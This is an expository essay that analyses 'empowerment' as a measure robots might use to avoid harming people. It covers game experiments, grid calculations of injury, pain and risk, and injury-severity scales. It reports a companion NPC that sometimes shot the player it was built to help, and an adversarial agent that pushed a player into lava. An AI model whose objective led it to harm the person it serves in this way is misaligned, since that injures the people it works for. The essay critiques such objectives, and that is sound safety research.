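Losing a sense reduces a person's empowerment only if they could influence what it registered. Salge and colleagues compare two agents on a grid with a box that neither can move. Only one agent can perceive the box, but both have identical empowerment everywhere, because perceiving something one cannot affect adds no outcomes. Similarly, a person who goes deaf loses empowerment only to the extent that they could once hear the effects of their own actions, such as a reply to a question. No longer hearing birdsong doesn't reduce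 their empowerment. In an open-loop calculation, neither does no longer hearing an approaching car, although hearing it could save the person's life, because the calculation doesn't allow them to react to anything before the horizon ends.

In all these examples, the forward model already includes what the injury does to the person. If the model omits an injury's effects, the injury does not reduce the person's calculated empowerment. Researchers encountered this problem in a computer game. Most of the evidence on how a robot might treat injuries also comes from that game; nobody could get hurt in Salge and Polani's laser simulation.

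### The companion that shot the player

The game came from work that preceded the 2017 proposal. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton set out to design a companion NPC (a non-player character, controlled by the computer) that could support a player in any game without instructions specific to that game. Salge and Polani reproduced figures from this paper a year later. Their captions credit a different 2016 paper, by Guckelsberger and Salge, but that paper is purely theoretical and contains no game, so Salge and Polani must have meant the one on companion NPCs.

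The player makes their way through rooms and corridors to a goal, past enemies who chase and shoot the nearest target. Player, companion and enemies take turns. A character can move one cell, shoot in the direction it is facing or do nothing, and it loses health when someone shoots it. On each turn, the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × (player's empowerment) + 0.2 × (companion's empowerment) + 0.3 × (transfer empowerment).

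The horizon is normally 2 steps. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the direction that Salge and Polani later advised against. It is meant to keep the companion near the player.

In the first test, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion could shoot the enemy. When the player was close to death, the companion killed the enemy, because the player's empowerment would otherwise have fallen to zero. It did so for any positive weight on the player's empowerment, and even if the enemy posed no threat to the companion.

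Guckelsberger and colleagues found that the companion defended the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health, so it did nothing to protect a player with health to spare. Salge told Quanta Magazine that if the player had ten health points, say, losing the first eight or nine made "no difference" to the companion, which occasionally shot the player itself.

The two accounts are consistent. Salge described the companion as looking two or three steps ahead. If each hit takes one point, the companion would ignore the loss of the first nine of ten points with a two-step horizon, or the first eight with a three-step horizon.

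A player with nine points could walk, turn and shoot as well as a player with ten. The player's empowerment was the same whether or not the companion fired, so the companion's choice depended on the other two terms, or on chance if those were also equal. Salge also mentioned giving the player's empowerment somewhat more weight than the companion's own. That could not have solved this problem by itself, because the difference in the player's empowerment was zero and would remain zero under any weight.

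A wound does not by itself lower the player's capacity, even though their simulated sensors included their own health. Capacity depends on how many different sensor readings the player could bring about. If their health will read nine whatever they do, they have as many possible outcomes as they would if it read ten.

### Making lost health reduce ability

Guckelsberger and colleagues attributed the problem to the game's treatment of health. They argued that an animal in poor health is both closer to death and less able to act, whereas in many games losing health is only a warning until none is left. They therefore changed the probabilities of each action's outcomes so that a character's ability declined with its health, and called this health-performance consistency.

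The rule uses the ratio γ = h/h_max, where h is the character's current health and h_max its maximum. An action has its normal effect with probability γ. Otherwise the result is the same as if the character had done nothing. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, give a tidier version, in which r is the present situation, r′ a possible next one, a the action and p the original probability:

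p′(r′ | a, r) = γ p(r′ | a, r) if r′ differs from r,

p′(r | a, r) = 1 − γ + γ p(r | a, r) if nothing changes.

The rule turns an injury into noise in the channel. With a horizon of one step, a person at full health on the open grid can reach five cells. At half health, each attempt to move fails half the time and leaves them where they were, while standing still always works.

| Health | Empowerment without the rule (bits) | Empowerment with the rule (bits) |
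|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.32 | 1.92 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.32 | 1.65 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 10 | 2.32 | 0.20 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rule, losing the first nine points does not reduce empowerment, and losing the tenth removes all of it. With the rule, each lost point reduces empowerment. The first reduces it most, by 0.40 bits, compared with 0.20 for each of the last five, because a small chance of failure greatly reduces the capacity of a channel that was perfectly reliable.

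With this change, the companion in the game protected the player from wounds as well as death, as intended, even though it looked no further ahead than before. But it did not treat wounds as forbidden. In a later scene where enemies threatened both characters, it saved itself first and let the player take a survivable hit.

The repair assumes that health and ability decline together. Guckelsberger and colleagues support this by citing a theoretical paper in which Guckelsberger and Salge argue that a living thing has to keep its ability to act in order to stay alive. The argument makes the link plausible, but it doesn't establish how much ability a given injury removes. Real bodies also have health to spare. Someone who has recovered from losing a kidney can do nearly everything they could do before, over any short horizon, but they are in much greater danger if anything happens to the other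 one. So the companion ignored the first nine points partly because of how the game worked and partly because the measure can miss a loss of spare health.

The rule also needs a number for health. A game supplies one, but a robot in someone's kitchen would have to estimate it from what it could see of the person, and its designers would have to decide how many points to subtract for a burn or a broken wrist. That is very close to defining harm, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule makes every action fail equally often, although a sprained ankle does not affect a person's hands or voice. The 2018 paper allows for a nonlinear relationship between health and ability. A designer could also give each kind of action its own reliability, but each refinement would require another judgement about how much an injury matters.

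### A longer horizon as the alternative

Salge told Quanta Magazine that a longer horizon could also have dealt with the problem, because a companion that looked far enough ahead would find uses for the player's spare health. Both papers on the game likewise present the health rule as a shortcut for companions with short horizons, and as unnecessary if the horizon is long enough.

A long enough horizon is hard to achieve in practice. The companion would need a horizon of at least 11 steps to defend a player with ten health points. A character in the game has six possible actions, so 2 steps give 36 action sequences and 11 steps give about 363 million, not counting the other characters' actions. Guckelsberger and colleagues add that looking so far ahead could make the companion overcautious.

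A longer horizon also helps only if the forward model predicts further danger, because spare health is valuable only when something may later reduce it. On a level with no enemies or hazards left, a player with one health point can go everywhere that a player with ten can, however many steps ahead the companion plans. Similarly, to register the loss of a kidney, a robot would need a horizon of years and a model of the illnesses and accidents that might occur in that time.

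### What an adversary did with the same rule

In their 2018 paper, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius reversed the companion's purpose by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight, so that the computer's character tried to reduce it. If injury lowers empowerment, we would expect such a character to hurt people when it can.

The researchers placed the adversary with the player on a platform surrounded by lava. Each had four health points and lost one for each step spent in lava. When the adversary could only move, it closed in on the player and blocked their way. When it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and cut off every route back to the platform. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them when they were nearly dead, which kept them alive and too weak to escape. A living player gave the adversary something to control, which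 raised its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

The adversary restrained the player when that was all it could do and injured them once it had the means. However, the researchers had specified throughout that lost health means lost ability, so the experiment confirms that this rule works as intended. It does not show what an adversary would have done without the rule.

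The researchers built their test scenes by hand and judged the behaviour by watching it. A later master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the method on a larger scale. It used 39,240 runs on 120 maps, with a game-playing program as the player. With adversarial settings, the computer's character lowered the player's score compared with one that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. Scores are only indirect evidence about injuries, but the results weaken the case that a companion of this kind reliably looks after the player.

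### Pain

Pain is a large part of what makes an injury bad, and health points do not capture it. Adding pain to the sensors in the robot's model of the person cannot make the robot avoid causing pain. This conclusion follows from the definition of channel capacity, as shown below, and is not an experimental result.

Let A be the person's actions, S everything they sense apart from pain, and P their pain, with S and P both read at the end of the horizon. A standard identity in information theory splits what the actions convey to both readings into two parts:

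I(A; S, P) = I(A; S) + I(A; P | S).

The last term is the extra information that pain gives about the person's actions once everything else they sense is known. Like any mutual information, it is never negative, so I(A; S, P) is at least as large as I(A; S) for every pattern of choices.

Adding a pain sensor to the model can never lower a person's empowerment, provided that the pain doesn't change what their actions do. Empowerment is the most information that any pattern of choices can convey. The pattern that conveys the most when the model leaves pain out conveys at least as much when pain is included, and some other pattern may convey more.

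Constant pain does not change a person's empowerment. A person on the open grid who will be in agony for all 4 steps, whatever they do, but can still walk normally has 5.36 bits of empowerment, the same as someone who is comfortable. Pain that throbs at random, regardless of what the person does, does not change it either.

Pain that varies with movement can raise the score. Suppose a sprained ankle hurts whenever the person moves but doesn't slow them down. At the end, they sense their position and whether the ankle hurts. They could finish in any of 41 cells with pain if they move on the last time step, or in any of 25 cells without pain if they stand still. That makes 66 distinguishable outcomes, or 6.04 bits. The sprain has added 0.69 bits, the same amount as a phone would. A painkiller would remove those bits, so a robot following the score would have a reason to withhold it.

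Designers could easily avoid this absurd result by having the model register whether the person has just moved, so that the pain adds no information, or by leaving pain out of the sensors altogether. But neither change would make pain count against an action. For that, the forward model has to represent the pain as limiting what the person can do. If the ankle hurts so much that they have to rest on every second step, they can reach only 13 cells, and the loss of 1.66 bits comes from the resting.

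Even if pain nearly always limits people, empowerment captures only some of those limits. Pain can distract people and make their movements clumsy, and the model can include both effects as noise. Pain can also discourage people from using the injured part, but the model can't include this because empowerment depends on what a person could do, regardless of what they would choose to do. Someone who avoids the stairs because their knee hurts has the same empowerment as someone who climbs them happily, as long as both could get to the top.

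In their survey, Salge and colleagues treat pain as separate from empowerment when they explain why animals need internal motivations. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Evolution has made pain a good enough proxy for the danger. They introduce empowerment as a proxy for fitness too, but one that tracks preparedness. An animal with both would have two different warnings, and nothing in the definition of empowerment makes it include pain.

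A designer who wants pain to count as lost empowerment has to decide when it makes an action unavailable to a person. Someone with a badly burned hand could still lift a full kettle if they had to. If the robot's model includes lifting the kettle among their possible actions, and treats it as being as reliable as before, the burn does not reduce their calculated empowerment.

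## Endangerment measured as expected loss of empowerment

Endangering a person means exposing them to a risk of injury or death. A robot that carries a pan of boiling oil past a child endangers the child even if no oil spills. Asimov's First Law forbids harm but doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. The robot that Salge and Polani propose would account for risk by averaging the person's empowerment over the situations an action could lead to, with death counted as zero. How much a danger lowers this average depends on whether the person can influence it and when it would occur.

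### Risks the person cannot influence

Suppose a person on the open grid has a chance p of dying within the next 4 steps, whatever they do, because a crane is swinging a loose load overhead. If they survive, they can reach any of 41 cells. If they die, the model records "dead" instead of a cell. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, because each message either arrives intact or is erased, and the receiver can tell which.

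Its capacity follows from the formula for mutual information. Before the action is known, there is uncertainty about whether the person will survive, written h(p), and about where they will be standing if they do:

H(S′) = h(p) + (1 − p) H(position).

Once the action is known, the position of a survivor is certain but survival is not, so H(S′ | A) = h(p). Subtracting this leaves (1 − p) H(position), which is greatest when all 41 cells are equally likely:

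E = (1 − p) × log₂ 41 = (1 − p) × 5.36 bits.

A 10% risk of death therefore lowers empowerment by 0.54 bits, to 4.82. The loss is the same if the load falls before the person's first step, since a 90% chance of 5.36 bits and a 10% chance of zero also average 4.82.

The loss is proportional to the risk of death, so dividing any other loss by 5.36 gives the risk of death that the robot would treat as equally bad.

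| Certain loss over 4 steps | Loss (bits) | Equivalent risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| One reachable cell out of 41 | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| Robot parked in the next cell on open ground | 0.11 | 2% |
| Leg injury that halves the person's speed | 1.66 | 31% |
| Locked room of 3 by 3 cells | 2.19 | 41% |

A robot following these scores would expose someone to a 30% risk of death rather than injure their leg, and would lock them in the small room only if the alternative were a risk of death above 41%. Few people would accept a 30% chance of dying to avoid a sprained ankle. The small risks are just as troubling, because a robot will face them more often. The robot would take a 0.5% risk of killing someone rather than block one distant cell. If it made that choice a hundred times, the chance of at least one death would be 39%.

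The trade-off looks wrong because the calculation gives so little weight to death. A dead person loses everything they would have done, but the score falls only by what they could have done in the next 4 steps.

The risk of death equivalent to the leg injury falls very slowly as the horizon lengthens, from 37% at 2 steps to 31% at 4, 24% at 10 and 20% at 20. The loss from the injury never exceeds 2 bits, while a healthy person's empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the area they can cover. For the equivalent risk to fall to 1%, that empowerment would have to reach about 200 bits, which would take a horizon of roughly 10³⁰ steps. The equivalent risk also depends on how finely the model divides space. With cells half as wide and 8 steps of half the length, it is 25%.

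### Poison and cliff edges

Some dangers arise only if the person acts. Suppose a bottle of fast-acting poison stands beside the person on the grid, and drinking it takes one step. The person can still reach all 41 cells but can now also die, which makes 42 distinguishable outcomes. Their empowerment is 5.39 bits, 0.03 more than without the bottle. The robot would therefore have a slight reason to leave the poison there, or even to bring it to the person.

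Salge and Polani describe an agent at the edge of a cliff that values being able to jump but does not jump. The example suggests a partial defence of counting dangerous options towards empowerment. The defence works when an agent is protecting its own empowerment, because the same agent chooses what to do. When a robot protects a person's empowerment, the person chooses, and a toddler who can reach bleach may well drink it. Channel capacity depends on what the toddler could do, so the likelihood that they will drink the bleach does not affect the result.

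The companion in the dungeon game used a forecast of the player's behaviour, but not in a way that would solve this problem. Guckelsberger and colleagues had it calculate the player's empowerment after its own move and the enemies' moves, before the player moved again. Walking into danger would therefore count as one of the player's options until the player had done it.

A robot could instead consider what people are likely to do with a dangerous object. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure of power, based on people's ability to reach goals and a model of how they behave. They expect a robot using this measure to weigh the options the object would give a person against the power the person would lose if harmed. The robot would hand the object over only if it estimated that self-harm was very unlikely. They have not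 analysed this hypothesis formally.

Another possibility is to change which outcomes count. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) mentions a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return to its starting point. Under that rule the poison would no longer raise the score, because a dead person cannot return to the starting point. It would not lower the score either, so the robot would have no reason to put the bottle out of reach.

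Accidents give the robot a reason to care about the cliff. Salge and Polani point out that if an agent's movements are noisy, it can't be sure of staying on the edge, and empowerment then pulls it slightly back. The grid shows how much noise this takes. Suppose a person stands on the last row of cells before a fatal drop. With a railing, they can reach 25 cells within 4 steps. Without one, they can reach the same 25 cells or jump. Suppose they also have a chance p of falling by accident, whatever else they do. As long as p is below about 4.6%, their empowerment is

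E = log₂(1 + 25 × 2^(−h(p)/(1 − p))).

Above that, accidental falls are so common that being able to jump on purpose adds nothing to their empowerment, which is (1 − p) × log₂ 25.

| Edge of the drop | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| With a railing | 4.64 |
| No railing, no accidental falls | 4.70 |
| No railing, 1% chance of an accidental fall | 4.62 |
| No railing, 10% chance of an accidental fall | 4.18 |

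The robot would prefer to keep the railing if the chance of an accidental fall within four steps was above about 0.7%. Below that, it would gain by taking the railing down, because the option of jumping would be worth more than the risk. A place where seven people in a thousand fall to their deaths within four steps is extremely dangerous, so this threshold is much too high.

### Harm that comes after the horizon

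A toxin that will kill the person on the fourth step, whatever they do, removes all 5.36 bits of their empowerment, but one that will kill them on the fifth removes none, because the calculation uses their sensor readings only at the end of the fourth step. Someone who has swallowed a poison that takes three days to work can at first walk, talk and use a phone as well as before. A robot with a short horizon would therefore calculate no loss of empowerment from letting them swallow it, or from loosening the wheel nuts on a car they will drive tomorrow.

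The loss appears once death comes within the horizon, and sometimes that leaves enough time to act. In the 2014 experiments, an agent in a simulated world of blocks tried to keep its own empowerment high over 15 steps. Touching lava killed the agent, and its actions could no longer move it. In one test, lava spread from the opposite corner every five turns and was going to cover the surface. At first it cut off very few locations and had little effect on what the agent did.

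The agents began to respond at about turn 10, as the lava closed off more of the world. Most put down a block and stood on it, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. This is good evidence that empowerment can protect an agent from a death that is near, certain and avoidable. But a single block could save these agents at the last moment, and many poisons have no remedy that works so late.

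Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation. They write that a robot weighing long-term effects "would need to extend its time horizon massively", which would require methods that handle longer timescales and several levels of hierarchy. One such method they describe, impoverished empowerment, keeps only the short action sequences that contribute most to the score and uses them as building blocks for longer ones.

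The lava experiments used a simpler shortcut, which was to sample 1,000 action sequences at random. With 12 possible actions per turn, there were about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 steps. With a fixed number of samples, computing time grows only in proportion to the horizon. However, Salge and colleagues note that the estimate becomes less accurate as the number of outcomes rises, and that the method can't be used directly when outcomes are random. For example, it could represent a toxin that always kills after ten steps, but not one that kills one person in ten. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) adapts a tree-search method to approximate empowerment maximisation, again in worlds with discrete states and actions.

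Even with unlimited computing power, designers could not choose the longest horizon, because a person's empowerment would be zero over any horizon that extended beyond their remaining life, whatever the robot did.

### Danger and unpredictability

Random events can lower empowerment without hurting anyone. Suppose that instead of a 10% risk of death, the person has a 10% chance of being jostled by a crowd and ending up, unhurt, on a random one of the 41 cells. If their sensors register the jostling as well as their position, their empowerment is 4.82 bits, the same as with the 10% risk of death. In both cases, there is a 10% chance that the outcome doesn't depend on what they chose to do.

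If the sensors register only position, the harmless jostling lowers empowerment more than the risk of death does. Jostling reduces it to 4.38 bits, a loss of 0.98, which is equivalent to an 18% risk of dying. Death can't be confused with a position on the grid, so the risk of death leaves the other readings reliable. The crowd, however, can move a person to any cell, including one they might have chosen, which makes every position reading less informative.

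*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani, shows the same effect in an experiment with colliding agents. The researchers placed two circular agents on a flat surface and measured the first one's empowerment over 4 steps from many starting points. The second agent turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first could predict, or stayed in place. Colliding with the random agent lowered empowerment substantially compared with the other two cases. The researchers concluded that an agent maximising its empowerment would avoid such collisions without a rule against them.

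The collisions in this model were elastic and did no damage, so the loss of empowerment came from the unpredictability. When the agents started out overlapping, some positions gave the first agent higher empowerment, because the rebound sped it up and let it reach more places. A robot that used this measure to protect a person might steer them away from a playful dog or a busy pavement, but it would rate an industrial press that closed on a fixed schedule about as dangerous as a wall.

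This can be useful, since unpredictable things are often dangerous. But the robot's own ignorance also counts as noise, so Salge and Polani expect that robots still learning how the world works may at first avoid complicated situations and other agents. They suggest such robots would need something like the socialisation that animals and people go through.

### The companion that avoided the player

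The companion in the dungeon game had this problem with the player it was supposed to help. Guckelsberger and colleagues had programmed it to assume that the player was equally likely to take any of six actions. Whenever a shot would have been fatal, the companion therefore assumed a one-in-six chance that the player would kill it on the next turn. This lowered its expected empowerment by about a sixth, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire.

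Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion was "very afraid of you" because it modeled the player as "kind of a psychopath". The player's score was likewise lower when the companion faced them, because the companion might use its weapon on them.

The designers solved the problem with a "trust assumption". Before averaging, the companion ignores any player action that would reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero with more than a set probability. It compares its empowerment before and after the player's move, so that it doesn't mistake an enemy's attack for the player's. Staying within the player's shooting range then scored higher, and the companion did so more often.

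Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, but describe the rule linking health to ability as a shortcut. As improvements, they suggest that the companion could adjust the likelihood of each action gradually, according to its effect on empowerment, or learn how players actually behave.

The trust assumption changes the forecast of what people will do but not the measure itself. It suits a game in which the player benefits from keeping the companion alive. Salge and Polani argue that it would let a real robot concentrate on actual threats instead of guarding against malevolent or negligent people. However, a harm rule has to cover negligence. If a robot protecting a factory worker trusted everyone nearby in the same way, it would ignore the possibility that a colleague might start a machine without looking. If it trusted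 nobody, it would treat every colleague as a potential killer. To avoid both errors, it needs realistic estimates of how often people do dangerous things, which the definition of empowerment does not provide.

### Averaging over a risk

Even if a robot's probabilities are accurate, it is debatable whether the robot should average over them. On average, a person who can reach 41 cells but has a 10% risk of death is as well off as a person in no danger who can reach only about 28. Many people would readily choose the second position.

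Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that channel capacity describes what a channel can carry over many repeated uses. Without noise, it is also the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, which makes sense for a single use. The 5.36 bits therefore correspond to 41 places where a person could be in four steps' time. The 4.82 bits describe an average over many attempts, but someone who dies on the first attempt cannot make another. Engineers have a similar difficulty with radio links that may fade for longer than a message can wait. Because an average would be misleading, they state a transmission rate together with the probability of an outage.

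Heitzig and Potham's alternative includes a parameter for aversion to uncertainty, so that a gamble counts for less than its average.

There is still a good case for averaging, because a robot that worked among thousands of people would take small risks many times, and averaging would minimize the total expected loss. If it refused every risk of death, it could not drive a car or hand anyone a kitchen knife. The more basic problem is the size of the loss assigned to death. If death counted as a loss of 1,000 bits instead of 5.36, a robot that averaged would rather injure someone's leg than expose them to a risk of death above 0.17%. That threshold is much more reasonable, but the designers would have to choose the 1,000 themselves by deciding how bad it is for a person to die.

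## Where rankings of bodily harm and rankings of empowerment disagree

A designer who sets the penalty for death at 1,000 bits is judging how severe death is compared with other harms. Doctors and epidemiologists routinely make such judgements and have turned them into scales. Comparing those scales with the empowerment figures shows which injuries a robot following the score would treat too lightly, and which restrictions it would treat as worse than a serious injury.

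### Two scales of severity

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1969 and is maintained by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), grades single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, the scale is based on anatomy and codes each injury's type, location and severity, including the threat to life. Only certain injuries receive a 6, and a patient's death does not by itself make an injury a 6. *Injury Severity Scoring*, a guide to the scores doctors use in trauma care, describes the grades as representing the threat to life, not as a comprehensive measure of severity.

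The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different diseases and injuries worldwide, ranks conditions by what it is like to live with them. Its disability weights run from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss equivalent to death. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, estimated them from surveys of about 61,000 people. Most questions described two hypothetical people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. The more the respondents agreed, the further apart the statistical model placed the two conditions. The researchers used other questions, about the benefits of different health programmes, to place the results on the scale from 0 to 1.

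| Injury | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Open wound | 0.006 |
| Broken kneecap, lower leg or ankle, short term | 0.050 |
| Concussion | 0.110 |
| Loss of one leg, without treatment | 0.173 |
| Loss of one leg, with treatment | 0.039 |
| Burn over at least 20% of the body, short term | 0.314 |
| Severe chest injury, short term | 0.369 |
| Severe chest injury, long term | 0.047 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, untreated | 0.732 |

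These weights are from the 2013 round, which covered 235 health states. *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*, from IHME, the institute that coordinates the study, covers 440.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) and disability weights rank injuries differently. A severe chest injury can kill within hours, but its short-term disability weight is 0.369, lower than the 0.405 for the worst level of disfigurement, which is not life-threatening. Disability weights also depend on time and treatment. An artificial leg reduces the disability weight for a leg amputation by more than three quarters, but it doesn't undo the anatomical damage that the AIS grades.

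The weights also vary with the people who supply them. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* applied the same method to 37,318 people in Japan and found weights that differed from the 2013 weights by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 conditions. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* used injured people's own accounts. For most types of injury, patients admitted to hospital reported larger losses than the general public had estimated. A year after a broken hip, for example, the weight was 0.273, compared with 0.058 for a treated hip fracture in the 2013 study. Bodily harm therefore has no single agreed ranking for empowerment to match, though some comparisons are clear enough that any reasonable ranking should get them right.

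### Five cases on the grid

The next table compares five events on the open grid over 4 steps. The burn is painful and leaves scars but doesn't slow the person down. It has the Global Burden of Disease study's disability weight for a burn over at least 20% of the body, and the leg injury has the weight for a broken lower leg. The study has no entries for a locked room or a firm grip. Both have a weight of 0 here because neither reduces the person's health.

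| Event | Empowerment lost (bits) | Rank by empowerment lost | Disability weight | Rank by health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe burn without loss of movement | 0 | 5 | 0.314 | 2 |
| Leg injury that halves the person's speed | 1.66 | 4 | 0.050 | 3 |
| Locked room of 3 by 3 cells | 2.19 | 3 | 0 | 4 (tie) |
| Held fast | 5.36 | 1 (tie) | 0 | 4 (tie) |
| Death | 5.36 | 1 (tie) | 1 | 1 |

The survey descriptions covered both symptoms and physical abilities, so the burn's weight may include some difficulty moving that this example rules out. But the weights for the burn and the broken leg are far apart, and their 95% uncertainty intervals don't overlap.

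The five events make ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on only three of them, each comparing death with another event. They put five pairs in opposite orders, and in the other two, one ranking has a tie and the other doesn't. These clear cases show that the conflict isn't confined to odd exceptions, though they don't show how often a robot would face it.

The burn ranks last by loss of empowerment because the person can still reach all 41 cells. The leg injury ranks below the locked room and the grip because it slows the person down but sets no absolute limit on where they can go. When empowerment is measured over 2 steps, the leg injury reduces it more than the locked room does, so the two rankings agree on that pair.

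The tie between death and the grip is harder to accept. Both leave only one possible outcome, which reduces the score to zero. A longer horizon breaks the tie if the robot expects to let go. Over 10 steps, a person whom the robot holds for the first 4 can still reach 85 cells, so the grip lowers the score by 1.38 bits and death lowers it by 7.79. But over 4 steps, if the robot could save someone from a truck only by holding them still for all 4, the rescue would score no higher than letting them die. Sleep and general anaesthesia create the same tie, since the person can do nothing for a while.

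In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Salge called keeping a person alive a "very basic bottom line", after which a robot guided by empowerment would create more possibilities for them. That order of priorities is sensible, but it isn't part of the empowerment measure. Death counts only as the largest possible loss of options over the time horizon used, and restraining a person can count as an equal loss.

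### Harm that leaves options in place

Pain doesn't by itself reduce channel capacity, but it strongly affects how badly people rate an injury. Salomon and colleagues give weights for disfigurement with and without itch or pain. Itch or pain raises the weight from 0.011 to 0.027 at the mildest level, from 0.067 to 0.188 at the middle level and from 0.405 to 0.576 at the worst. The weights without itch or pain show that people also count visible scarring as a loss of health, even though scars don't limit a person's movement across a grid.

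A position sensor also can't detect other consequences of injury, such as incontinence. In an earlier round of the study, the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck left out incontinence, and the injury's disability weight was 0.047. The weight rose to 0.296 after the researchers added it. A designer could add bladder control to the robot's model of what the person can do, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing, as the researchers did.

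Violations of the body are harder to capture with an empowerment score, because they need not cause pain or lasting damage. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) describes someone who breaks an unconscious person's arm and then restores it to its original state. He considers the first act a harm, even though the second makes up for it. Because the person is unconscious, their empowerment is zero throughout, and neither act changes the score.

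Injury scales may also miss this kind of harm. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin criticises a theory that defines harmful states by comparison with a healthy body, partly because it may not capture what is harmful about rape. The same criticism applies to a scale that grades wounds. A measure of empowerment would register the restraint involved in an assault while it lasted, but afterwards only the assault's effects on the person's abilities.

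### Options lost without injury

The disability weights do not count being locked in a room as a loss because Salomon and colleagues set out to measure lost health, which they distinguish from the broader idea of lost welfare. A person in a locked room is as healthy as before, but hardly anyone would say they are as well off.

Empowerment does register this loss, and there is some evidence that losing control is bad for people in itself. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people's mental health suffers when their actions have no effect or seemingly random effects. They also cite experiments by Dari Trendafilov and Roderick Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

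However, the score falls whenever the person loses an option, even one they would never have used. Blocking one distant cell out of 41 lowers the score by 0.04 bits, and the burn doesn't lower it at all, so the robot would choose the burn. If it were carrying a pan of hot oil, it would sooner spill the oil on someone's back than put the pan down on a cell the person could otherwise have walked to. Giving the person's empowerment more weight would not help, because the penalty for the blocked cell would grow while the penalty for the burn stayed at zero.

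### Injuries that make no further difference

In the dungeon game, the player could lose most of their health points without losing empowerment until the designers linked health to ability. Real injuries can also leave empowerment unchanged when one body part can stand in for another. Losing one arm doesn't reduce empowerment if the other can work a phone, but then losing the second reduces it by 0.69 bits. People judge even the first loss to be harmful, giving one missing arm a disability weight of 0.118 without treatment and two a weight of 0.383. Similarly, loss of distance vision in one eye has a weight of 0.017, and blindness 0.187.

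In both rankings, losing the second of a pair of organs is worse than losing the first. Empowerment correctly reflects that the remaining organ matters more once the other is gone, but it wrongly gives the first loss no weight.

An injury also can't lower a person's empowerment once it is zero, so breaking the leg of someone whom a robot is already holding fast doesn't change their score. An untreated spinal cord injury at the neck has a higher disability weight than one below the neck, 0.732 compared with 0.623. But if neither person has a wheelchair and the model includes only their position, both have zero empowerment, even though the person injured below the neck can still use their arms.

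### Injuries offset by better tools

A person's empowerment depends on their tools as well as their body, so a tool can make up for an injury. The disability weights partly reflect this. Treatment lowers the weight for losing both legs from 0.443 to 0.088, but the person still counts as less healthy than someone with two legs.

Suppose a robot injures someone's legs so badly that they can't walk, then gives them a motorised wheelchair that can travel two cells per step. They can now reach 145 cells in 4 steps, up from 41 when they could walk. Their empowerment has risen by 1.82 bits, so by this measure the two actions together have made them better off.

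The robot has no reason to injure anyone if it can just hand over the wheelchair, because the person would have the same 7.18 bits of empowerment with healthy legs. But it has no reason to protect the legs either, because the chair takes the person everywhere they could walk, and faster. If the robot could provide the faster device only by replacing a limb with it, it would remove the limb.

Shiffrin argues that providing a benefit can't justify an injury the way preventing a greater harm can. Doctors may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is necessary to save the patient's life. They may not break a healthy patient's arm without consent to provide some great advantage, even if the advantage is larger than the harm. She sees this as evidence that harms matter more than benefits of comparable size. Empowerment is measured in bits, and a bit gained cancels a bit lost, so it gives harms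 and benefits equal weight.

### People with unequal abilities

When a robot has to choose between people, its choice depends on how much empowerment each person starts with. A person who can reach 41 cells loses 5.36 bits of empowerment by dying, while someone whose leg injury limits them to 13 cells loses 3.70. If the robot could save just one of them, it would save the more mobile person. It would even choose a 70% chance of saving that person, worth 3.75 bits, over saving the other for certain. In a model that includes only position, someone who can't move at all has no empowerment to lose, so the robot would have no reason to save them.

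Disability is only one source of this bias. A person on the grid with a phone has 6.04 bits, so their death would count for more than the death of someone without a phone, and a prisoner's death would count for less than either. Klyubin and colleagues gave wealth and rank as examples of what empowerment was meant to capture. A robot that added people's bits with equal weights, as Yang and colleagues' assistant did, would therefore tend to favour people who already had more power.

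Small improvements count for more when a person is less mobile, because the scale is logarithmic. One extra reachable cell adds 0.11 bits for a person who can reach 13, but only 0.03 for a person who can reach 41. A robot deciding whose path to clear would tend to help the less mobile person, even though it would leave that person behind in a fire.

A disabled person could reasonably object that this measure counts their life for less because of a disability that already puts them at a disadvantage. The objection also applies to disability weights if rescuers use them to count the health they save. A year of life for someone with a treated spinal cord injury below the neck would then count as 0.704 of a year, because the injury has a weight of 0.296.

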